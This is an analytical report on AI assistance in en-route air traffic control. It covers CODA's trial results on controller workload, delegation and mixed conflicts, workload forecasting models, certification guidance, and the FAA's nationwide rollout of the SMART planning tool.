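The workload and fatigue forecasts also need a harder test. The researchers set the model's parameters using data from a November 2024 exercise, and CODA illustrates the model's performance with a scenario from that same exercise, so a close match is expected. Cañas and colleagues, who developed the model, warn that psychological models built to fit past data often predict new behaviour poorly. The March trial was a better test, but Bonelli gives no error rates for it.

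### Two accounts of the workload result

CODA (2025) announced on its website on 29 July that its validation activities had shown improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, but Bonelli's presentation in December reported no significant change in workload. The announcement covers a concept workshop, a small real-time simulation and the March trial, whereas the conference paper Bonelli presented analyses the final exercise.

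The earlier activities are unlikely to provide strong evidence of lower workload. A workshop can record what controllers expect of a concept, but not how much effort it takes to use in traffic. The small simulation appears to be the November 2024 exercise, which CODA describes as a step towards validating and refining the prediction models, so it may not have compared working with and without an assistant.

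The measures may also differ. In the project's assessment scheme, workload is measured from body signals, while trust, acceptance and situation awareness are measured with questionnaires. A controller might feel that the assistant helped even if the brain signals showed the same effort. Workload may also have fallen slightly in the March trial, in which case the website may be calling this an improvement while Bonelli calls it non-significant.

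CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) reports that the project submitted a second version of its full results between the two statements, so the analysis could also have changed. Bonelli's account is the better guide to the trial because it concerns a single exercise, and a project coordinator has little reason to understate a benefit. The website does not identify the measure or exercise behind its claim about workload.

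### A good score for teamwork

Bonelli's positive verdict on the partnership between controller and AI draws on an index called the Human-Machine Performance Envelope. It combines three kinds of data:

- the controller's mental state, from the sensors
- the interaction with the AI, from questionnaires on trust, acceptance, how well the controller understood the AI, and situation awareness
- the results of the work, from simulator records of trajectories, safety and the number of instructions

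The idea extends the human performance envelope, the range of conditions within which a person performs acceptably. High workload need not push someone outside that range if other factors, such as good attention, compensate. A separate experiment, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), calculated an index of the envelope for 17 controllers from brain signals alone. The controllers handled heavy traffic for 24 minutes while automation went from high to ordinary and then returned with faults. Higher index values went with better performance, as judged from reaction times and from ratings by an expert and the controllers themselves. However, about a fifth of the brain recordings contained interference, and the researchers replaced those stretches with synthetic values.

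Teamwork can score well on CODA's broader index even when workload has not fallen, because trust or safety can improve instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to assess the partnership as a whole. But Bonelli also calls the index a strong indicator of collaboration between controllers and AI, which is harder to establish. The index already includes the questionnaires and traffic results that an assessor would normally use to judge collaboration, so it is bound to agree with them to some extent.

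Bonelli also hopes the index could help automation adapt in real time. Sensor readings are available while the controller works, but the system would have to interrupt the controller to ask questions about trust. A live version would therefore have to leave out some of the data that distinguish this index from an ordinary measure of mental state.

### Why giving away flights saves less than it seems

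Controllers look for conflicts between pairs of aircraft. When a machine takes over a flight, the controller still has to consider whether that flight could conflict with the ones they have kept. A conflict between an aircraft handled by the controller and one handled by the machine is called a mixed conflict.

The number of possible pairs of aircraft gives a rough idea of the problem. This table assumes a sector with 15 aircraft, where the machine resolves conflicts between its own flights and the controller remains responsible for all other conflicts.

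| Flights given to the machine | Pairs held by the controller | Mixed pairs | Pairs held by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 3 |
| 5 | 45 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Delegating five of the 15 flights removes only 10 of the 105 pairs from the controller's search for conflicts. These numbers do not measure workload, because the controller can dismiss many pairs at a glance when the aircraft are at different levels. Delegation also saves radio calls and routine instructions, but it reduces the search by much less than a third.

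Choosing which flights to delegate is difficult for a related reason. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) analysed work at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre and recommend starting with "basic" flights that need little attention. They note that a 1990s proposal to group problem-free flights separately relieved little workload, because controllers already paid those flights little attention. They conclude that a machine should also take flights that need active control. Delegating those flights relieves more workload, but they are also more likely to conflict with the flights the controller keeps.

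CODA's proposals were planned for shortly before each flight entered the sector, and this timing may have reduced the saving further. De Rooij and colleagues note that controllers begin looking for conflicts as flights approach, and settle most of them when the pilot first calls. A careful controller would therefore check the flight against the other traffic before agreeing to hand it over, and would already have done much of the thinking by then. Even in the high-autonomy setting, the controller needed to check the flight to know whether to take it back.

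### Following a mixed conflict

Suppose two aircraft are at flight level 360, each flying at 480 knots. One is eastbound and 40 NM from a crossing point, and the controller has it. The other is northbound and 42 NM from the same point, and the machine has it. If neither turns, they will pass about 1.4 NM apart in roughly five minutes. The Delft analysis breaks the controller's work into these steps:

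1. The controller compares the levels on the two labels. For a flight under the controller's own command, this refreshes something already known. A delegated flight may have faded from the controller's mental picture, and the machine may have changed its level or route in the meantime.
2. Because the levels match, the controller checks whether the tracks converge.
3. They do, so the controller considers speed and timing. At Maastricht, a tool can project both flights forward and calculate how close they will come. An automatic alert also appears when the system predicts a loss of separation within six minutes, so it would already be on the screen in this case.
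4. The controller decides whether to act now or wait. Distant conflicts sometimes disappear by themselves. With a mixed conflict, the controller also needs to know whether the machine is about to act.
5. The controller looks for a solution, starting with familiar ones. Turning the northbound flight behind the other would work well, but the machine has that flight. The controller can take it back, turn the eastbound flight instead, or give the machine both.
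6. The controller checks that the chosen turn will not cause trouble with any other flight, including delegated ones, and sends the instruction. Afterwards, the controller has to check that the aircraft complies and usually has to send it back to its route.

Every step except the second can take longer than it would if the controller were handling both flights, because the controller has to recover information they would otherwise have kept up to date.

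If the controller and the machine act without coordinating, they could leave the conflict unsolved. The two aircraft will pass about 8.7 NM apart if only the eastbound flight turns 20° right, to pass behind the northbound one, and about 11.5 NM apart if only the northbound flight turns 20° left, to pass behind the eastbound one. But if the controller orders one of these turns and the machine orders the other at the same moment, the aircraft will again pass about 1.4 NM apart, and about a minute sooner than before. These figures ignore the time the aircraft take to turn. A planner and an executive avoid this problem by talking to each other. A controller working with a machine needs a rule, set beforehand, for which of them acts, and has to be able to see the machine's planned action.

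De Rooij and colleagues consider several rules for mixed conflicts. Leaving every mixed conflict to the controller makes responsibility clear but gives the controller all the extra work. The machine could instead propose a solution, which the controller would have to read and judge. Having the machine always steer its own flights around the controller's could save the most work, but the best solution may be to move the controller's flight. The controller can also delegate that flight to the machine, which then resolves the conflict alone but might give the flight further instructions the controller had not wanted.

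Bonelli reports that responsibilities in the Madrid trial were relatively clear, but does not report which rule applied to mixed conflicts or how many occurred. Mixed conflicts are therefore a plausible but unproven source of the extra monitoring. The Delft analysis draws on earlier research and on watching two controllers for two hours each. De Rooij and colleagues had not yet tested or timed its steps. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, six controllers accepted the idea of sharing a sector with automation, but seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated.

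The Madrid controllers may have had the opposite difficulty. If they kept watching the AI's flights, they preserved their awareness but saved little effort. Ignoring those flights would have lowered their workload until a mixed conflict surprised them, so a lower workload score would not have been an improvement.

If CODA's prediction software leaves out a delegated flight entirely when it recalculates the controller's state, it will underestimate the remaining work, because the controller still has to monitor that flight. The assistant could then overestimate how much it had helped and return tasks too early.

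### What four controllers can show

A trial with four participants is too small to show that the assistant has no effect on workload. If it had none, and each controller's workload were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. A test that only counts how many controllers' workloads rose or fell therefore couldn't reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, even if workload fell for all four.

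A test that uses the size of each change can reach statistical significance only when the effect is large. In a standard paired test with four people, the average change has to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If that standard deviation were 10 points on a 100-point scale, average workload would have to fall by about 16 points. Johnson found an average reduction of about half a standard deviation across studies of adaptive automation. A reduction of that size would probably go undetected, although Johnson's figure and the 1.6 threshold are not on exactly the same scale.

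Brain sensors produce thousands of readings, and each controller can repeat a task in several traffic patterns. This extra data helps describe how those four people responded, but it can't replace data from more people. The same limit applies to the favourable results for stress, fatigue and vigilance.

Even a small trial can reveal extra work that the designers overlooked, and monitoring delegated flights is a plausible example. To separate its effect from that of learning, researchers could train controllers until their workload stops falling from run to run, then compare sessions with and without delegation. Eye tracking would show how much time controllers still spend on the flights with yellow circles. If delegation still did not reduce workload and controllers kept checking those flights, more practice would not help, and the designers would have to change which flights the machine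 takes or who deals with mixed conflicts.

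## Why workload is hard to predict before a system is in service

CODA's researchers could at least watch controllers use a prototype. AUTOPACE, an earlier European project, tried to predict controllers' workload under automation that was expected by 2050 but that nobody had built yet. *Mental Workload in the Explanation of Automation Effects on ATC Performance* (Cañas, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) explains the psychological model behind the prediction.

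### A forecast from a model of attention

In AUTOPACE's scenarios, sectors are much larger than today's, several controllers work in each one, and software has already removed conflicts from the planned trajectories. Each controller does the work of both executive and planner, and has one of three roles in each task. Monitoring means watching what the software does, approving means judging its proposal before it takes effect, and applying means choosing one of its options and carrying it out.

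Cañas and colleagues list 21 responsibilities, including keeping aircraft apart and issuing holding instructions. With high automation, the controller only monitors 19 of them and approves the other two. With medium automation, the controller monitors six, approves six and applies nine.

The model treats attention as a limited supply of mental resources and defines workload as a ratio:

*W* = *D* / *A*

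Here *D* is the resources the task demands and *A* is the resources available for it. Demand comes from

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ

where *w*ᵢ is the load on one mental channel, such as seeing, understanding, projecting, deciding or speaking, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the extra cost when two channels interfere. To take invented numbers, if reading a label costs 3 units and listening to a pilot costs 2, doing both at once might cost 6.

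AUTOPACE assumed that automation changes the available resources as well as the demand, whereas older theories assumed that it changes only the demand. Fatigue and stress affect how much attention a person has, and engagement affects how much of it the person devotes to the job. A controller who only monitors is less engaged than one who approves or applies, and so devotes less of their attention to the job.

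Suppose manual control requires 40 units of attention and the controller devotes 80, for a workload of 0.5. Automation cuts the demand to 20, but the controller gets bored and devotes only 40, so workload is still 0.5. Then the automation fails and demand jumps to 60. A controller as engaged as under manual control would have a workload of 0.75, but the bored controller's is 1.5 until their attention recovers, a difference in preparedness that the equal workloads before the failure did not show.

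This example also shows a weakness in the model. Cañas and colleagues associate the out-of-the-loop problem with low workload, but they also explain it by a drop in the resources devoted to the task, and under their formula that drop raises workload. The ratio alone cannot show who is at risk, so a forecaster would need to know both the demand and the resources, and the resources are much harder to estimate.

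### What AUTOPACE could check

The project used COMETA, a program from CRIDA, to test the model. A traffic simulation with no human participants generated events, such as an aircraft entering the sector. COMETA then looked up the tasks each event would cause and the mental resources those tasks would need. The researchers had adapted the list of tasks to the future roles.

According to COMETA, today's controllers spread their effort fairly evenly across seeing, understanding, projecting, deciding and speaking. Future controllers would put most of their effort into understanding and projecting. Projection would matter more with medium automation, because controllers would still have to choose between solutions, and understanding would matter more with high automation.

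Cañas and colleagues say that such a model is validated when it responds as a human controller would in the same situation. Nobody does the job they modelled, so they compared the results with another theory's predictions about levels of automation, and the two agreed. This is weak support, because the researchers had written the future roles into the program, and a task list with little deciding or speaking will produce output with little of either. COMETA also calculated only demand, so they could not use it to test the assumption about available resources, the most original part of the model.

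Even the traffic forecast was uncertain. The scenarios use annual traffic growth of 2.7% from 2015 to 2050. Cañas and colleagues convert this to a total increase of 94.5%, which is 35 times 2.7%, without compounding. With compounding, the increase would be about 154%.

The model is still better than subtracting the automated tasks from the controller's list, a method that can only predict a benefit. But forecasters have little operational experience to compare its predictions with. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions.

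### Automation creates checking work

Approving a proposal takes more effort than it seems to. Cañas and colleagues point out that the controller has to monitor the traffic first and then judge whether the software is right. De Rooij, discussing the Delft research, said that checking a solution can take as long as finding one.

Safeguards add to this work. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) summarises guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, on how AI should work with people. The software should be able to ask the user to cross-check a decision, respond when the user rejects a proposal, and alert a user who is deciding badly under time pressure. These requirements are sensible, but each adds an exchange that takes some of the controller's time.

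Missing information can also create work. In the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), reviewers from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) note that the project's en-route assistant does not seem to show how uncertain its forecasts are. If so, controllers cannot tell which forecasts need checking and have to either check them all or trust them all.

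The controller has to handle the net workload, which is the original work minus what the automation removes plus what it creates. This invented example shows the change for one controller in one hour.

| Change | Minutes an hour |
|---|---|
| Work the automation removes | −12.0 |
| Checking 20 flights for 20 seconds each | +6.7 |
| Six false alerts of 30 seconds each | +3.0 |
| Four hand-backs of 45 seconds each | +3.0 |
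| Net change | +0.7 |

The automation removes 12 minutes of work and adds 12.7, so the controller is slightly worse off. If the checks take half as long, the added work falls to 9.3 minutes and the automation saves 2.7 minutes. The break-even point is 18 seconds per check, so a designer who expected 17 seconds when the true figure was 20 would wrongly predict that the automation reduces workload.

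A forecast can also leave out the checks. EUROCONTROL's capacity method does not record scanning, so analysts who treated the checks as scanning would count only the alerts and hand-backs and predict a saving of six minutes.

Minutes are only a rough measure of effort. Four hand-backs may be easy to handle over a quiet hour but could be unmanageable if they come at once. Checks also interfere with the controller's other visual work, and AUTOPACE's formula is meant to account for this kind of interference.

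### Controllers are still learning during a trial

Practice could shorten the checks, so an early trial may overstate the workload a system will eventually cause. Bonelli attributed CODA's unchanged workload partly to controllers still learning the system. Trials usually allow little time for learning. MINIMA's controllers trained for 45 minutes, whereas trainees at NATS, according to Carvell and colleagues, spend five months on a basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. Experienced controllers don't need five months to learn a new tool, but 45 minutes is unlikely to be enough to establish new habits.

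Workload can also fall over time because controllers become complacent. The SafeTeam Consortium warns that repeated use of an advisory tool, especially under high workload, may lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the invented example, a controller who has learned to check a flight in 10 seconds saves the same time as one who has stopped checking half the flights.

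The SafeTeam reviewers suggest that NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire, could help researchers understand such risks. On its own, it would be a poor way to detect automation bias, because skilled and complacent controllers can both truthfully report low effort. Researchers could distinguish the two groups in a simulator by occasionally giving controllers wrong advice and recording who notices.

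The software's performance can change too. The reviewers found no way for SafeTeam's assistant to detect drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the training data. If drift began after a trial and raised false alerts in the example from six to ten an hour, controllers would lose two of the 2.7 minutes they had gained, and the trial results would not have shown this.

### Failures are too rare to observe

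If an automated monitor fails once in 1,000 hours, researchers who observe 40 hours of work with it have only about a 4% chance of seeing a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours without a failure.

Researchers therefore stage failures, but this changes how people behave. In the 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation missed one conflict in five. At that rate, careful checking soon catches a miss, and participants learn to expect failures. A controller whose tool has worked without a failure for a year has much less reason to check it and much less practice in taking over. So a trial with staged failures can overestimate how much checking controllers will do day to day and underestimate how hard a real takeover will be.

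Average workload also hides the brief peaks that failures cause. Ten minutes of extreme workload in 1,000 hours barely changes the average, though those minutes may be the only time the controller's spare capacity matters. Cañas and colleagues add that a failure can cause stress, panic and erratic behaviour. They simulated failures, but a program that calculates only demand can't show how stress reduces a person's ability to meet it.

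IFATCA's policy is that if controllers are responsible for decisions, they should always be able to manage their airspace safely when their tools fail. A centre that followed this policy would have to base its traffic limits on controllers' workload without the tools, even if the tools rarely failed.

### There is no agreed measure to predict

Testing a workload forecast also requires a reliable measurement of workload. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies that used machine learning to estimate workload, mostly from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. David Kaber, who led the first Multitask experiment, co-wrote the review.

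Software of this kind learns from examples that researchers have labelled with the correct workload. In 41 of the studies, the labels came mainly from task difficulty or people's performance. In another 21, they came from people's own ratings, and the other 13 used rules or a mixture of methods. Das and colleagues found no consensus on which method is best.

The choice of labels matters because the software learns to reproduce them. If researchers label every difficult task as high workload, the software learns to recognise task load, even if an experienced person finds the task easy. Ratings come closer to measuring a particular person's effort, but they have the usual drawbacks of a questionnaire filled in afterwards.

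On average, the software was right 85.6% of the time when researchers tested it on people whose data it had learned from, and 80.3% of the time on new people. These averages come from different studies, so the gap is only a rough guide. At one reading a minute, 80% accuracy would mean about 12 wrong readings an hour.

One system in the review classified workload with 95% accuracy within one level of task difficulty, but with only 72% accuracy across levels and 54% across different tasks. This matters for new automation, which changes the controller's task from controlling to supervising. A sensor calibrated during manual work could measure the same controller's workload incorrectly during supervision, and researchers might then mistake the error for an effect of the automation.

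Few researchers have tested workload measurement as part of a working system. In 64 of the 75 studies, they proposed a system that would respond to workload but did not build it. They tested one with people in only seven studies, including the experiment by Aricò and colleagues with student controllers.

Even a good measure might miss the saving in the invented example. Saving 2.7 minutes on 40 minutes of work is a reduction of about 7%, which would probably not show up on a low, medium and high scale like the one in CODA's software. Differences caused by recent demand could also hide it, since controllers in NASA's experiment gave different ratings to periods with the same traffic.

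### Managers may use the saving for more traffic

A trial normally compares workload at the same level of traffic, but a control centre can respond to lower workload by admitting more flights. The AUTOPACE scenarios already include such an increase, combining heavier traffic and larger sectors with fewer roles for people. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues likewise write in *HUCAN*, a paper on certifying automation, that AI will reduce human workload and that Europe needs more automation to increase capacity. If controllers use the time they save to handle more flights, that time no longer reduces their workload.

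IFATCA, which represents controllers, warns that designs which put management goals first can reduce the buffers that help controllers deal with unexpected events. It also asks whether a tool is for safety, capacity or both. Controllers have an interest in keeping those buffers, and the warning does not measure what managers have done. But the concern is reasonable because researchers promote automation as a way to handle more traffic.

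Suppose a controller in the earlier example has 40 minutes of work an hour before automation, and the version with shorter checks cuts this to 37.3. If traffic then rises by 10% and work rises in proportion, the controller has 41.1 minutes of work, more than before automation. Traffic growth of about 7% would erase the saving. Work could also rise faster than traffic because conflicts depend on pairs of aircraft. When a sector goes from 20 aircraft to 22, the number of pairs rises by 22%, from 190 to 231.

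At 41.1 minutes, the sector is still just below EUROCONTROL's overload threshold of 42. But if the automation fails, the controller has to handle all the traffic by hand, which now takes 44 minutes. Before traffic rose by 10%, this would have taken 40 minutes, so the controller could have coped. The centre has therefore used up its margin for a failure, although the workload figures for normal operation still look acceptable.

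Researchers could partly deal with this by running trials at the traffic levels managers intend to allow, both with the automation working and after it fails. Managers would have to state those levels before the trial.

### Machine Basic Training tests the AI on its own

Carvell and colleagues come from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They adapted part of the NATS course for new controllers to create Machine Basic Training, which assesses whether an AI agent can control traffic to the standard expected of a trainee. The "human in the loop" in their title is an instructor who watches and grades the agent as it controls the traffic alone.

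The Machine Basic Training tests use a digital copy of the human course's simulator and its fictional sector, Medway. An agent completes three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade each run on a four-point scale and write a report, and a certified assessor then gives an overall grade for each skill. The human course covers safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, but Machine Basic Training leaves out the last two.

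Two agents took the test. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the most efficient set of trajectories.

This table shows which skills the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

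Assessors reported that both agents had kept the aircraft separated. But NATS also teaches trainees to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. Assessors noted six occasions on which Hawk failed to do this, and one unsafe clearance, and these help explain the safety grades.

The grades also depend partly on who gives them. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by agents and trainees, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59. Agreement was well above chance and about as good for agents as for trainees.

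Machine Basic Training does not measure a working controller's workload. Including human factors would not change that, because on this course the term covers a trainee's attitude and resilience. The safety grade is still relevant to anyone who will supervise an agent. If an agent climbs one aircraft towards another and plans to stop the climb later, the supervisor has to keep watching in case the second instruction never comes. If the agent fails before giving that instruction, the controller has to resolve the conflict in the time left. An agent that ensures separation would need less watching and would leave a safer situation if it failed, but measuring how much work this saves would require a trial with controllers.

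### European guidance and certification research

EASA's guidance classifies AI by its relationship with the user. Level 1 AI assists a person, while Level 2 AI works with a person through cooperation or collaboration. According to IFATCA's summary of the guidance, a cooperating system helps users achieve their own goals and doesn't need to share their view of the situation. In collaboration, the person and the system work towards a shared goal. They have to exchange information about the situation and be able to change plans and tasks as they go. EASA expects a collaborating system to be able to assess a solution the user suggests and to negotiate.

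These levels do not measure workload. A higher level could reduce a controller's work because the system handles more by itself, or increase it because the controller has to interact with the system. Even a simple tool at level 1 can overload a controller if it gives too many false alerts.

The HUCAN project studied how to prepare highly automated systems for certification, and its method allows fuller consideration of workload. Lanzi and colleagues assess a design in ten areas, including human factors. Assessors first describe the people and equipment, then identify things that can vary, from ordinary reaction times to rare system failures. They combine these into critical scenarios, evaluate them, and either change the design or collect better data if the results are too uncertain. For example, assessors could examine a monitor failing during peak traffic, a combination that a short trial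 is unlikely to produce by chance.

However, HUCAN does not provide the missing workload measurement. Its toolbox includes simulations with people only from level 5 on a nine-level scale of how ready a technology is for its users, when much of the design may already be fixed. Expert reviewers found the approach sound, but developers had difficulty applying it and asked for practical guidelines.

Lanzi and colleagues also compared EASA's guidance with the methods used in SESAR projects. They conclude that SESAR has a mature process for assessing human factors, while EASA lacks both standard methods for this and performance indicators specific to AI. A developer seeking approval may therefore have to show that people can work well with a system when there is no common test for this.

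The rules are also incomplete for tools that only give advice. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, national authorities have no dedicated certification route for advisory tools that forecast traffic complexity. European rules would make the air traffic control provider responsible for validating such a tool under its own safety management system. The consortium points to CAA guidance on evaluating controllers' workload, so this validation does call for a workload assessment. But the provider making that assessment often also decides how many flights to admit, so it has an interest in finding spare capacity.

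The CAA also encourages continuous monitoring after a tool enters service, such as tracking how often controllers intervene, how long conflicts take to resolve and how often sectors become overloaded. These figures can reveal changes that a short trial missed, such as the effects of drift or extra traffic, though they don't measure mental effort directly.

### The American rollout of SMART

The United States took a different approach in autumn 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced AI planning software called SMART. According to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), SMART combines about 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and disruption from weather. Traffic managers plan the flow of flights and do not keep individual aircraft apart. SMART does not monitor separation either, so a failure would not suddenly return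 that task to a controller.

*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes an $875 million effort to make American airspace more efficient, which critics said would not solve bigger problems with air traffic control. The software debuted in the Washington area in September. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that many experts were sceptical of how the FAA was introducing it.

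Members of Congress sought a pause in the Washington rollout of SMART. The FAA instead extended it to the airspace of all 22 American en-route centres in November (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). The expansion followed concerns in Congress about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

Officials presented SMART mainly as a benefit to passengers. In the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the FAA promises fewer delays and cancellations, and in the summary it says that SMART's recommendations will improve airspace management and flight scheduling. Neither the title nor the summary includes a figure for controllers' workload.

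Planning software can still affect that workload by influencing how many flights reach a sector and when. Suppose a sector expects 40 flights in one hour and 30 in the next. Based on the curve from ICAO's simulated sector, the executive controller's workload would be about 72% in the first hour and 49% in the second. If traffic managers delay five flights, both hours have 35 flights and a workload of about 60%. The total work hardly changes, but the controller stays below the 70% limit.

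Traffic managers could also use the better forecast to fill both hours. With 39 flights in each, workload would stay just under 70% for two hours, and the sector would handle 78 flights instead of 70. The controller would avoid the peak but lose the quieter hour after it. Whether SMART makes controllers' work easier therefore depends partly on how managers use it.

The FAA could have learned more about SMART's effect on workload from a slower rollout. Only about seven weeks passed between the first reports of the launch and the nationwide expansion. With SMART in all 22 en-route centres, the FAA can still compare workload before and after its introduction, but it no longer has centres without SMART to show how workload would have changed anyway.
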